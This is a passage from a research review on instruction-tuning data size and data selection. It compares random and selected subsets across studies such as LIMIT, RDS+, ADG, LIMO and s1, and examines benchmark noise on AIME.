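The same difficulty affects the whole SOS-Bench trend. Public datasets differ not only in size but also in their sources and in which people or models wrote the responses, and the largest are often mixtures that cover many kinds of task. If a model trained on several million examples outscores one trained on a few thousand, the extra variety may be the reason. Feuer and colleagues name prompt diversity alongside size as a leading predictor of performance, and their results suggest that size helps little without it.

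In two comparisons, large datasets built for one specialty did not produce higher scores than the alternatives. FLAN, a collection of traditional language tasks, has 1.9 million examples, about 18 times as many as the 106,000 in a human-written part of Tulu. On a group of general language tests, the model trained on FLAN scored 34.1 and the one trained on Tulu scored 35.2, a difference well within the margin of error. In coding, a specialist dataset with 2.8 million examples produced a score of 5.3, compared with 18.6 for Bagel, a general mixture of four million examples. Zhou and colleagues had similarly concluded that quantity alone may not help.

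Training recipes also varied. Feuer and colleagues used other groups' published models where they could, trained the rest themselves, and retrained some of the published ones as a check. Their version of the UltraChat model scored 43.6 on LiveBench's instruction-following questions, while another group's scored 31.4. This 12-point gap between models trained on the same dataset is larger than the spread among the three datasets in the table above.

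They trained their own Llama models for two epochs or 10,000 updates, whichever came first. That is a substantial amount of training for a large dataset, but with a thousand examples and a batch size of 64, two epochs would be about 31 updates, a small fraction of what Moon and colleagues found necessary for LIMA's data. Any model trained this way on a very small dataset would have been at a disadvantage, which would make the trend too steep.

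Scores on tests with known answers can also depend on how the question is formatted. An assistant is built to take input in a certain template, which marks where the user's message begins and ends. Feuer and colleagues ran one Mistral-7B model on LiveBench with three different templates. Its average score was 14.1 with the best template and 3.8 with the worst, and its instruction-following score fell from 38.7 to 8.2. An answer key removes the effect of a judge's bias toward bullet points, but the wrong template can still lower the score.

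### A random thousand

A year earlier, in LIMIT, Jha et al. had isolated the effect of size more cleanly by drawing each random subset from a single dataset. They used two MosaicML base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, and two of the company's general instruction datasets. One has 59,300 examples, drawn from Dolly and a set of conversations collected by Anthropic. The other has 56,200 and adds math problems, database queries and a lot of reading comprehension.

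Their known-answer test was MosaicML's Eval Gauntlet, with 34 benchmarks in five categories: world knowledge, commonsense reasoning, language understanding, symbolic problem solving and reading comprehension. It includes MMLU and BIG-bench, another large collection of tasks. To stop lucky guesses from counting, the gauntlet converts each accuracy $s$ into

$$\frac{s-c}{1-c},$$

where $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. A model that gets 30% on a four-option test thus scores only 6.7%.

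MPT-7B scored as well when trained on a random 5,000 examples from the first dataset as when trained on all 59,300. MPT-30B did as well with a random 1,000 examples from the second dataset as with all 56,200. Because the subsets were random, these results support using small datasets but aren't evidence for careful selection.

Both models trained on LIMA's thousand examples improved on their base models but scored below those trained on MosaicML's data, especially in reading comprehension. On LIMA's 300 test prompts, GPT-4 ranked the LIMA models higher, using a judging prompt that did not allow ties.

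| Base model | MosaicML training data | Preferred over the LIMA model |
|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | Random 5,000 | 40.9% |
| MPT-7B | All 59,300 | 45.3% |
| MPT-30B | Random 1,000 | 20.5% |
| MPT-30B | All 56,200 | 39.3% |

The last two rows complicate the claim that a thousand examples suffice. The two models scored about the same on the gauntlet, yet the one trained on the full dataset did nearly twice as well against LIMA. GPT-4's judgments apparently reflected a difference that the benchmark scores did not. Jha et al. observed that LIMA's models wrote longer responses with more bullet points, so style may have influenced the judgments, but they still favored LIMA on 300 prompts from the second MosaicML dataset's own test set.

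Jha et al. got good results on both kinds of test by combining LIMA with the same random subsets, for a total of 6,000 examples for the smaller model and 2,000 for the larger. On the gauntlet, both models scored very close to versions trained on the full datasets. GPT-4 preferred the smaller model's answers to those of a version trained on LIMA alone 65.1% of the time. For the larger model, the figure was 46.7%, close to an even split.

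Two observations help reconcile these results with Raghavendra and colleagues'. MosaicML had designed its datasets to improve scores on traditional benchmarks, so in both studies models did better when their training data resembled the test. The tests also measured different skills. Most of the gauntlet requires a short answer or a choice among options, and a base model can already do much of that. GSM8K requires several correct steps in a row, and a model can make a mistake at any of them. This may explain why a thousand examples would bring a model most of the way to its best performance on the first kind of task but leave plenty of room for improvement on the second.

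Each result in LIMIT comes from a single training run because the researchers could not afford repeats, so they could easily have missed small differences between a subset and the full dataset. LIMIT also left out the gauntlet's programming category.

### Newer base models

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison on models newer than MPT (2023), including Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They cut ten datasets to 1,000 examples each, trained a range of base models on each dataset, and report results mainly for ten of those models. Their 12 benchmarks cover math, coding, knowledge, exams and instruction following, which they test with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

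At equal size, LIMA did not produce substantial gains compared with Alpaca and UltraChat, both of which helped fairly consistently. This weakens the idea that curation explains LIMA's success, because the Alpaca examples were a random thousand from the dataset that AlpaGasus had found to be full of errors. The best predictor of improvement was how easily the base model could predict the training text, which may have put LIMA at a disadvantage because much of it consists of forum posts and other human writing.

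Scores depended heavily on the kind of data. Math datasets raised scores on GSM8K and a harder math test, and a coding dataset raised them on coding and several other tasks. FLAN lowered most scores but raised those on Natural Questions, whose questions are part of FLAN. Some base models benefited from nearly every dataset and others from hardly any, so a result from one base model may not hold for another.

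For three of the models, Harada and colleagues also compared training on 1,000 examples with training on 20,000. They drew a map that places models close together if they assign similar probabilities to the same text, and the larger datasets moved the models only slightly. This suggests that most of the change happens early. But two models can be close together on this map and still differ in accuracy, since a single wrong step in a math problem changes the answer but barely changes the probability of the whole text.

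O'Neill and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters kept improving with new data. Tripling the number of examples improved predictions on held-out text in every experiment, by an amount that depended mostly on the dataset rather than on model size. Each model went through its data once, so tripling the examples also tripled the training, but repeating the same examples more than twice was no substitute for new ones. Prediction of held-out text is not a measure of accuracy, though within a fixed recipe and dataset it tended to rank models in the same order as a judge built for the task, with rank correlations from 0.38 to 0.88 in magnitude. The business tasks in these experiments each require a model to learn a particular job, so they are closer to Raghavendra and colleagues' math problems than to LIMA's travel advice.

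## Do carefully selected subsets beat random subsets of the same size?

A model trained on a selected tenth of a dataset may beat one trained on all of it even if the selector picked badly, because a random tenth might have won too. If $S$, $R$ and $F$ are the scores after training on the selected subset, the random subset and the full dataset, then

$$S - F = (S - R) + (R - F).$$

The selector deserves credit only for $S - R$. The rest of the gain would have come from any subset of that size.

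Much of a selected subset's gain over the full dataset can come from its smaller size. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 52,002 examples of Alpaca-GPT4 and on various subsets of 10,000, then averaged its scores on six known-answer benchmarks. The full dataset gave 64.0 and a random subset 66.8. SelectIT, a selector that has a model rate each example and takes account of the model's confidence, gave 65.5. It beat the full dataset but did worse than the random subset, so a comparison with the full dataset alone would make it look successful. The paper's own method, ADG, had the best score at 69.1, but more than half of its five-point gain over the full dataset came from using fewer examples.

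A random subset probably beat the full dataset here because the developer had already post-trained the model. Further training on older, weaker data could easily harm such a model, and training on 10,000 examples involved a fifth as many updates as training on the full dataset.

### How a selector scores an example

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) is the filter from *From Quantity to Quality*. For an instruction $Q$ and a response $A$, it is a ratio of losses:

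$$\text{IFD}(Q, A) = \frac{L(A \mid Q)}{L(A)},$$

where $L$ is the average of $-\log P$ over the tokens of the response, with or without the instruction in view. If the loss is 2.0 without the instruction and 1.0 with it, the IFD is 0.5. If the instruction lowers the loss only to 1.9, the IFD is 0.95, and the selector prefers this example on the theory that the model has more to learn from it. Before scoring, the model trains briefly on about a thousand varied examples.

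A long response can also have a high ratio, even when the instruction is easy. The model can predict most of the response's tokens from earlier ones, so the instruction adds little to the prediction. In Alpaca-GPT4, the responses that IFD selected averaged 317 tokens, compared with 193 for those that ADG selected.

DEITA relies on ratings instead. Its developers had ChatGPT produce more complex or better versions of examples and rate them, and trained a smaller model to give similar ratings cheaply. DEITA then takes examples in order of their combined score for quality and complexity, starting with the highest, and skips any that are too similar to one already taken.

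RDS+, short for representation-based data similarity, needs to know what the model is for. The user supplies a few sample questions and answers from each target task, called queries. A language model reads every query and every candidate, and RDS+ averages the model's internal states $h_i$ over the $L$ tokens of each text:

$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}.$$

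Later tokens get more weight because their states reflect more of the text. In a text of four tokens, the weights would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. RDS+ then measures the cosine similarity between each candidate's weighted average and each query's. It cycles through the queries, adding the most similar candidate still available for each one, until the subset is full. If there are several target tasks, it cycles through those too, so that no single task fills most of the subset.

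### Sixty configurations

Diddee and Ippolito (2024) note in *Chasing Random* that papers on data selection very commonly report that selected subsets beat the full dataset. They instead compared random subsets with subsets chosen by IFD, DEITA, AlpaGasus's filter or taking the longest responses. They trained LLaMA-7B in more than 60 configurations, using four source datasets and subsets of up to 10,000 examples, with three random draws as the baseline.

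On 300 AlpacaEval prompts with length control, only DEITA consistently beat random selection. IFD was the best selector on the Dolly dataset with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. Some reversals like this may be noise, since 300 prompts leave a margin of error of almost 6 points. The models trained on the smallest subsets also received only about 23 training updates, which may have hidden real differences between selectors.

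The choice of benchmark mattered as much as the choice of selector. Win rates on AlpacaEval were only weakly related to accuracy on IFEval when the subsets had 1,000 examples, and the relation was close to negative at 10,000. Random selection came last on MMLU alone but was competitive on an average of seven known-answer tasks. On LLMBar, which asks a model to pick which of two responses really follows an instruction, the full datasets consistently beat both selected and random subsets, although the test had only 100 items.

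One control suggests that the selectors do identify useful data. Diddee and Ippolito drew random subsets only from the examples that no selector had chosen, and these did worse than everything else in most tests. An ordinary random subset evidently includes enough of the useful examples to perform about as well as a selected one.

The researchers also estimated what it would cost to run each selector on rented hardware or, for AlpaGasus's filter, through a commercial model.

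| Dataset | AlpaGasus's filter | IFD | DEITA | Training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (15,000) | $3.70 | $32.07 | $9.98 | $5.20 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | $12.66 | $111.15 | $33.80 | $15.60 |
| FLAN (88,000) | $21.46 | $188.20 | $57.20 | $28.60 |
| WizardLM (about 200,000) | $50 | $427 | $130 | $216 |

Running IFD cost two to seven times as much as training on the whole dataset, and DEITA saved money only on the largest dataset. The developer must still train the model on the subset afterwards. Saving money is therefore a poor reason to use these selectors for a single training run, though a developer who trains many models on the same subset pays for selection only once. Selection also costs little enough that a real gain in quality would easily justify it.

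### Six selectors and a million examples

Most selectors became known for results on datasets of 50,000 to 200,000 examples, often from a single source. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six of them on OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and on about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT use. Each selector chose 10,000 examples. The researchers also drew five random subsets of that size and reported each one's score.

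The table gives each selector's average score minus the mean of the five random runs. The averages cover reasoning, grade-school math, coding, MMLU and IFEval.

| Training data | Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | Llama3-8B, OpenHermes | Qwen2-7B, WildChat | Llama3-8B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | −2.6 | −2.2 | −5.3 | +0.2 |
| IFD | −3.0 | −4.3 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| SelectIT | −0.1 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
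| Cross-entropy | −4.1 | −5.4 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| DiverseEvol | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| ZIP | +0.7 | −0.1 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Full dataset | +1.6 | +4.2 | +2.5 | +1.2 |

LESS selects examples that would change the model in the same direction as a set of target examples, and cross-entropy selection takes the ones the model predicts worst. DiverseEvol and ZIP are mainly designed to avoid redundancy. Xia and colleagues conclude that no selector consistently beat random selection by more than a point. ZIP came closest, leading by over a point in two of the four columns.

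The five random runs per column allow a simple check on this conclusion. If selection made no difference, each selector's score would have a one-in-six chance of beating all five random scores and the same chance of falling below all five, so we would expect about four of the 24 results in each group. Five beat the best random run, and ten fell below the worst. The selectors as a group show no advantage over random selection, and several hurt performance.

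Xia and colleagues also ran a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks two groups of scores together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The smallest *p*-value they report is 0.30, and they take the results as evidence that none of the selectors beats random selection. But comparing one average score with five random ones can't give a one-sided *p*-value below 1/6, because a selector no better than chance would rank first of the six that often. To reach 0.05, they would have needed at least 19 random runs for each selected one.

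The test apparently pooled scores from different benchmarks. The *p*-value of 0.30, for cross-entropy on Qwen2-7B and WildChat, can be reproduced exactly by comparing the selector's six benchmark scores and their average with the same seven figures from each of five random runs, pooled into one group of 35. This mixes IFEval scores of around 40 with math scores of around 82, and such large gaps between benchmarks hide any difference between selectors. In the same column, a selector that beat the random mean by five points on *every* benchmark would still get a *p*-value of about 0.11, so the published scores are much better evidence than the test.

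Random selection did as well as most of the selectors, but the full dataset beat the mean for 10,000 random examples in every column, by up to 4.2 points, though training on it also gave the model far more updates.

Xia and colleagues think random selection does well because it preserves the variety of the original data. When they clustered OpenHermes and had four of the selectors choose from every cluster, four of the eight scores rose by more than half a point, but all eight remained below the random mean. The researchers had also changed some of the methods to make them practical for so much data. For example, LESS normally selects data for a specific task, but they gave it a thousand random examples as its target, so its poor results are weak evidence of how well it works for its intended use.

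Selecting by length worked better. Taking the longest examples from each cluster raised Llama3-8B's score above the random mean by 3.2 points on OpenHermes and 2.2 on WildChat. This result supports Zhao and colleagues' case for long responses and doesn't rely on a model judge. But Qwen2-7B gained nothing on OpenHermes and lost slightly on WildChat, and in the ADG experiments the same method scored almost three points below random selection when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on WizardLM data.

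### Choosing 326,000 examples from 5.8 million

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* contains both the clearest failure of a selection method and the strongest evidence for selection. The researchers took the sources behind Tülu 2, an openly documented assistant, and restored all the examples its developers had left out. This produced a pool of 5.8 million examples, 4.1 million of them from one dataset. A plain random sample would come mostly from that dataset, so the researchers also tried balanced random selection, which takes equal numbers from each source until a source runs out.

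Researchers selected 326,000 examples, the same number as in the original Tülu 2 mixture, and trained Llama-2-7B on them. Only the scores for the random subsets are averaged over more than one run.

| Training data | AlpacaEval | SQuAD | GSM8K | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.9 | 81.5 | 18.0 | 44.5 |
| Balanced random | 43.2 | 87.9 | 21.8 | 47.5 |
| IFD | 57.4 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 35.7 |
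| Tülu 2's human-curated mixture | 54.4 | 86.9 | 22.7 | 49.5 |
| RDS+, queries from the seven tests | 45.6 | 89.0 | 35.2 | 50.9 |
| RDS+, queries from Arena-Hard | 59.4 | 81.3 | 36.2 | 50.4 |

IFD scores 14 points higher than balanced random selection on AlpacaEval but 71 points lower on SQuAD, which asks questions about a Wikipedia passage. A reader who saw only the AlpacaEval results would conclude that IFD is an excellent selector.

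The model could probably still understand what it read. SQuAD's score measures the overlap in words between the response and a short reference answer, so a correct two-word answer inside a 20-word sentence scores only 18%. The researchers had noticed this in pilot runs and added three worked examples to the prompt to keep answers short, but a model trained on IFD's choices may still have written long ones. Longer responses may well have raised its score on AlpacaEval, which the researchers ran without length control. But style can't be the whole explanation, because IFD also trailed balanced random selection by almost 6 points on MMLU, and even without SQuAD its average was about 2 points lower.

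RDS+ beat balanced random selection by 3.4 points on average, and Tülu 2's human-curated mixture by 1.4. With 326,000 examples, about 6% of the pool, it came within 0.1 points of a model trained on the entire pool, and with more than a million it did better than that model. This is good evidence that selection can work, but 326,000 is more than 300 times as many examples as LIMA used.

RDS+ also had an advantage over random selection because its queries came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, though they weren't those questions themselves. To remove that advantage, the researchers tried queries from other sources. RDS+ did almost as well with prompts from Arena-Hard, but its lead over balanced random selection shrank to 0.3 points with prompts from WildChat. They then repeated the experiment with the data behind Tülu 3, a successor, selecting 939,000 examples for Llama-3.1-8B.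 Queries from the benchmarks gave an average of 76.1, against 74.7 for balanced random selection. Arena-Hard queries gave an average of only 67.3, despite the highest AlpacaEval score of any method, 84.5. A developer who doesn't know what the assistant will be used for can't count on RDS+ to beat random selection.

Selection for a single known task showed a benefit with far fewer examples. The researchers also selected 10,000 examples separately for each of seven tests and trained a model on each set. RDS+ averaged 50.5, compared with 41.1 for balanced random selection. On GSM8K, RDS+ roughly doubled the score, from 16.5 to 33.9, using only eight sample problems as queries. IFD's average, by contrast, fell from 38.7 to 35.8 when the pool grew from 200,000 examples to 5.8 million. A larger pool should help a good selector, but it also contains more odd examples that happen to score highly.

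Selecting 10,000 examples from the full pool takes about 190 times as much computation as training on them, by the researchers' formula, because a model has to read all 5.8 million. For 326,000 examples, selection takes about six times as much computation as training. RDS+ gave better results than spending the same computation on a larger random subset only when it selected roughly 326,000 examples or more.

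### Newer selectors

Developers of newer selectors have responded to some of these criticisms. Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, address errors in the ratings. In one example, a user asks where a gunshot injured Donald Trump in 2024, and the response denies that anyone shot him. The rating model gave the response 5 out of 5, while a person gave it 1.

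Their method, DS2, compares each rating with those of the two most similar examples. It uses the disagreements across the whole dataset to estimate how often the rating model makes each kind of error, such as giving a 5 to an example that deserves a 2. It then replaces the most suspicious ratings and favors unusual examples among those with high scores. The method is weakest in assuming that similar examples deserve similar ratings, since a right and a wrong answer to the same question can look almost identical. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that averaging over many examples limits the effect of such cases.

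The DS2 paper reports that 10,000 examples chosen by DS2 beat the full pool of 300,000, and that 1,000 chosen by DS2 matched or beat LIMA's 1,000. The comparison with LIMA holds the size constant and suggests that an automatic method can replace LIMA's hand curation. But neither comparison measures $S - R$, the advantage over a random subset of the same size.

ADG, the method from the Qwen2.5 example, comes with a random control in every setting, and its developers trained and tested each model with five seeds. For each instruction, ADG has the model write five answers with a lot of randomness in the choice of words, and converts each answer into a vector of length 1. With $\mu$ as the mean of the five vectors, it calculates

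$$D = 1 - \lVert \mu \rVert^2, \qquad I = 1 - \frac{\gamma_1}{\sum_j \gamma_j}, \qquad \text{score} = 0.6D + 0.4I.$$

$D$ is large if the answers differ a lot. The $\gamma_j$ measure how much the answers vary in each direction, with the largest first, so $I$ is large if the answers vary in several directions rather than along one line. ADG sorts the instructions into 1,000 clusters by topic and takes the highest-scoring ones from each.

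These are the average scores on six known-answer benchmarks, with 10,000 examples for ADG and random selection:

| Model and source of data | Full dataset | Random | ADG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca-GPT4 (52,000) | 47.2 | 46.1 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WizardLM (70,000) | 49.6 | 48.0 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CoT (100,000) | 40.2 | 38.7 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alpaca-GPT4 (52,000) | 64.0 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
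| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, WizardLM (70,000) | 63.3 | 64.7 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CoT (100,000) | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.7 |

ADG beat random selection by 2.3 to 6.5 points, with no judge involved. Older selectors also did better here than in Xia and colleagues' experiments. Seven competing selectors beat random selection in 28 of 42 results, and IFD did so in five of its six. This may be because the pools were smaller, or because both models were already assistants and had less need for varied examples of how to act as one.

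ADG is sensitive to its settings, however. On Alpaca-GPT4 with Llama, its score fell from 50.9 to 46.2 with 500 clusters and to 45.9 with 2,000, about the same as random selection. Sampling ten answers instead of five gave 45.7, and a higher sampling temperature gave 42.9. Li and colleagues describe the published settings as sweet spots, but those settings did best in all these comparisons on the same benchmarks as the main results, so some of the lead in that row may come from a lucky choice of settings. Luck can't easily explain the other five rows, if the settings stayed the same. ADG also ranks examples sensibly, since training on the 10,000 it scored lowest gave only 37.9.

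In *H-MSAE*, Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the newer tests, selecting 50,000 of Tülu 3's 939,000 examples. Like Yang and colleagues, they used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the data, but theirs arranges the features from broad to specific. Their method, also called H-MSAE, favors examples whose features the subset doesn't yet cover, weighted by DEITA's quality score. It also limits how many examples come from each length range, with higher limits for longer conversations.

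Cui and colleagues compared it with random selection on six known-answer benchmarks and three tests with a model judge. These are H-MSAE's leads, in points, from single runs:

| Model | Known-answer tests | Judged tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +1.7 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.5 | +4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, already post-trained | +0.8 | +5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.5 | +4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.5 | +4.8 |

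The researchers note that the gains are larger on the judged tests, which they call subjective. The one large gain on tests with known answers, for Qwen3-8B, may be partly due to a bad random run, because the model trained on the random subset scored 67% on MMLU while all the other Qwen3-8B models scored about 78%. The judged tests make up half of the overall average, so H-MSAE still has a higher average than random selection on Llama and Mistral despite giving fewer right answers.

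Part of the gain on judged tests comes from length. Cui and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen3-4B with three seeds, drawing the random subsets under the same length limits as H-MSAE's. H-MSAE's lead on judged tests was then 1.9 points, less than half its lead over ordinary random subsets. On tests with known answers, its lead grew to 2.6 points, though the scores of the models trained on random subsets varied there by over a point between seeds. H-MSAE's selection therefore seems to have helped this model in ways that length doesn't explain.

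How well 50,000 examples could replace the full 939,000 depended on the model. On the known-answer tests, all three Qwen3 base models scored within a point of their full-dataset results when trained on the H-MSAE subset. Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.4 points higher with the full dataset, and 11 points higher on GSM8K.

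## Did a thousand worked solutions suffice for mathematical reasoning?

In early 2025, *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended LIMA's claim to competition mathematics. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long worked solutions to difficult problems. LIMO used 817 examples in its first version and 800 in a revised one, and s1 used 1,000. Both fine-tuned models beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on AIME 2024.

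AIME has an answer key, so these results can't be due to a judge's preferences. But AIME has very few problems, and the starting model could already do a lot of math.

### Long solutions from stronger models

In both datasets, each example is a problem followed by a solution that can run to thousands of tokens. A stronger model wrote the solution, typically trying an approach, checking the result and sometimes starting again.

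Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking solve each one. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either the 7- or 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 could answer, which left 24,496. They then repeatedly picked a subject at random and a question within it, favoring questions with long solutions. They exempted 384 of the final thousand questions from these filters because they trusted the sources. They didn't require the solutions to be right, and their grading model judged only 53.6% of them correct.

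For the revised LIMO, Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and kept 2,125 that a strong reasoning model solved in only one to three of 32 attempts. Three models, including the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, wrote solutions. The researchers filtered these for accuracy, then ranked them with a formula that gave 30% of the weight to length. The other 70% depended on how often a solution used words that signal checking ("verify"), doubt ("perhaps") and connection ("therefore"). The top 800 solutions became the dataset.

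These are the main scores from the two papers. MATH500 has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Model or training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ye and colleagues* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% | 25.8% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% | 42.9% |
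| LIMO, revised | 800 | 63.3% | 95.6% | 70.7% |
| *Muennighoff and colleagues* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| *Both papers* | | | | |
| o1-preview | | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

Budget forcing controls how long a model reasons. To extend the reasoning, the program blocks the ending when the model starts to end its reasoning and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work. The program can also cut the reasoning short. Budget forcing helped s1 solve two more AIME problems.

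The NuminaMath comparison is weak evidence about the effect of quantity because its solutions are ordinary worked answers without the long self-checking, and training on them left the model worse than it started. OpenThoughts is a better comparison because its solutions also came from R1. LIMO beat it by 13 points with less than a hundredth of the data.

### Thirty problems

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. By the usual formula, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about ±18 points. According to the s1 abstract, the model beat o1-preview by "up to 27%", which is a relative figure. The AIME scores were 56.7% and 44.6%, a gap of fewer than four problems.

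Scores also change when a model attempts the same 30 problems again, because it picks its words partly at random. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran each of several dozen reasoning models ten times on AIME. The standard deviation between runs was mostly 3 to 6 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs, which would reduce that noise to a point or two but wouldn't make up for having only 30 problems.

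The testing setup also affects scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, could move a score by up to 15 points, and that running one model on different computers moved it by up to 8. A 7-billion-parameter relative of s1 scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another.

Muennighoff and colleagues removed the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, but scores still changed significantly between runs. Two solutions might agree for thousands of tokens, then differ in one because of a tiny numerical discrepancy, and end with different answers. The two papers' scores for the unmodified Qwen model, 16.5% and 26.7%, differ by about three problems.

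This noise affects the evidence that a thousand examples were *enough*. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a model on all 59,000 examples, which scored 53.3% on AIME against 50.0% for s1. They concluded that the full set offered no substantial gain, but their 95% interval for the difference runs from the full-set model being 13 points worse to 20 points better. The MATH500 interval is tighter, at about 2.5 points either way, so using the smaller dataset probably reduced accuracy little on easier competition problems. Training on it took 7 GPU-hours instead of 394.

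The evidence for selection was a little stronger. A model trained on a random thousand examples from the same pool scored 36.7% on AIME, and the interval for its gap below s1 ran from 3 to 27 points. A model trained on examples chosen evenly across subjects, without regard to difficulty, scored 26.7%, the same as the starting model before training on any of these examples. Each of these results comes from one training run.

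### The same models, tested again

A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1.1 on the same thousand questions with the same procedure, but replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later tested s1.1 alongside s1, the first LIMO model and several models trained on far more data. All are based on Qwen2.5-32B. They ran each model eight times on every AIME 2024 problem.

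| Model | Examples | Earlier published score | Average of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 35.8% |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7% | 56.3% |
| LIMO, first version | 817 | 56.3% | 53.8% |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 66.0% | 64.2% |
| R1-Distill | 800,000 | 72.6% | 64.2% |
| OpenThinker2 | About 1 million | | 71.7% |

The original s1 lost 14 points, while s1.1 and LIMO roughly kept their scores. Some of s1's loss may come from the higher temperature in Sun and colleagues' test, but replacing the solutions to the same thousand questions added 20 points in that test, more than going from 1,000 examples to a million did. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried solutions from Claude 3.7, which were worse for training than R1's. So the number of examples matters less than which model wrote them. R1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on far more data. A thousand examples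 were enough to pass on much of an existing model's skill, which is a smaller claim than saying that a model can learn competition math from a thousand examples.

The retest also undermines LIMO's main comparison. OpenThinker, trained on the OpenThoughts data from the same starting model, scored 64.2% on AIME when Sun and colleagues tested it, but the version Ye and colleagues trained themselves scored 50.2%. On GPQA Diamond, the published model scored 61.6% and theirs 42.9%. Something in Ye and colleagues' training or testing must have put the larger dataset at a disadvantage. The revised LIMO's 63.3% on AIME is about equal to the published OpenThinker's score. Matching it with 800 examples instead of 114,000 is still impressive, but more data didn't make the model worse.

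Smaller models gain more from additional data. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter versions, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with ten runs on each AIME and three on the other tests:

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% | 38.7% |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 19.0% | 21.0% | 80.8% | 48.2% |
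| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 20.3% | 18.0% | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 30.5% | 26.0% | 88.3% | 55.6% |
| OpenThinker2 | About 1 million | 53.0% | 41.0% | 81.6% | 46.9% |

On AIME 2024, OpenThinker2 leads s1.1 by 34 points at this size but by only 15 at 32 billion parameters. A thousand examples improved the smaller model on every test, but it could have learned much more. The last row also shows that a bigger dataset doesn't help on every test. OpenThinker2 did worse than its predecessor on MATH500 and OlympiadBench, two tests its developers had left out of their announcement. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that the developers had tailored the data to the tests they reported.

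### Medium problems and hard ones

Sun and colleagues divided the AIME 2024 problems into four tiers. Four were easy, ten medium, twelve hard and four extremely hard. If a model's accuracy on the tiers is $E$, $M$, $H$ and $X$, its AIME score is

$$\frac{4E + 10M + 12H + 4X}{30}.$$

s1.1 scored 100%, 91.3%, 31.3% and zero on the four difficulty tiers, or 56.3% overall. OpenThinker2 scored 100%, 97.5%, 64.6% and zero, or 71.7% overall. The hard tier, third of the four, accounts for 13 of the 15 points between them.

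The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on new sets of R1's solutions. About 500 to 1,000 solutions were enough to raise its accuracy on the medium problems from 14% to around 90%. The subject hardly mattered, as models trained on a thousand solutions from a single branch of math, such as algebra or geometry, solved between 87.5% and 93% of the medium problems. Short solutions and Gemini's solutions didn't work as well.

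The jump from 14% to 90% is real, but the 90% is partly a product of how the tiers were defined, so it supports LIMO and s1 less strongly than it seems to. Sun and colleagues called a problem medium if models with small training sets, such as s1.1 and LIMO, solved it more than half the time. Those models were bound to do well on medium problems, and a model trained in a similar way probably would too.

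On the hard problems, accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples:

| Examples | Medium | Hard | All 30 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.3% |
| 500 | 82.5% | 11.5% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 93.4% | 28.4% | 55.7% |
| 2,000 | 92.5% | 38.5% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 91.3% | 47.9% | 62.9% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 52.1% | 66.7% |
| 20,000 | 93.8% | 49.0% | 63.8% |

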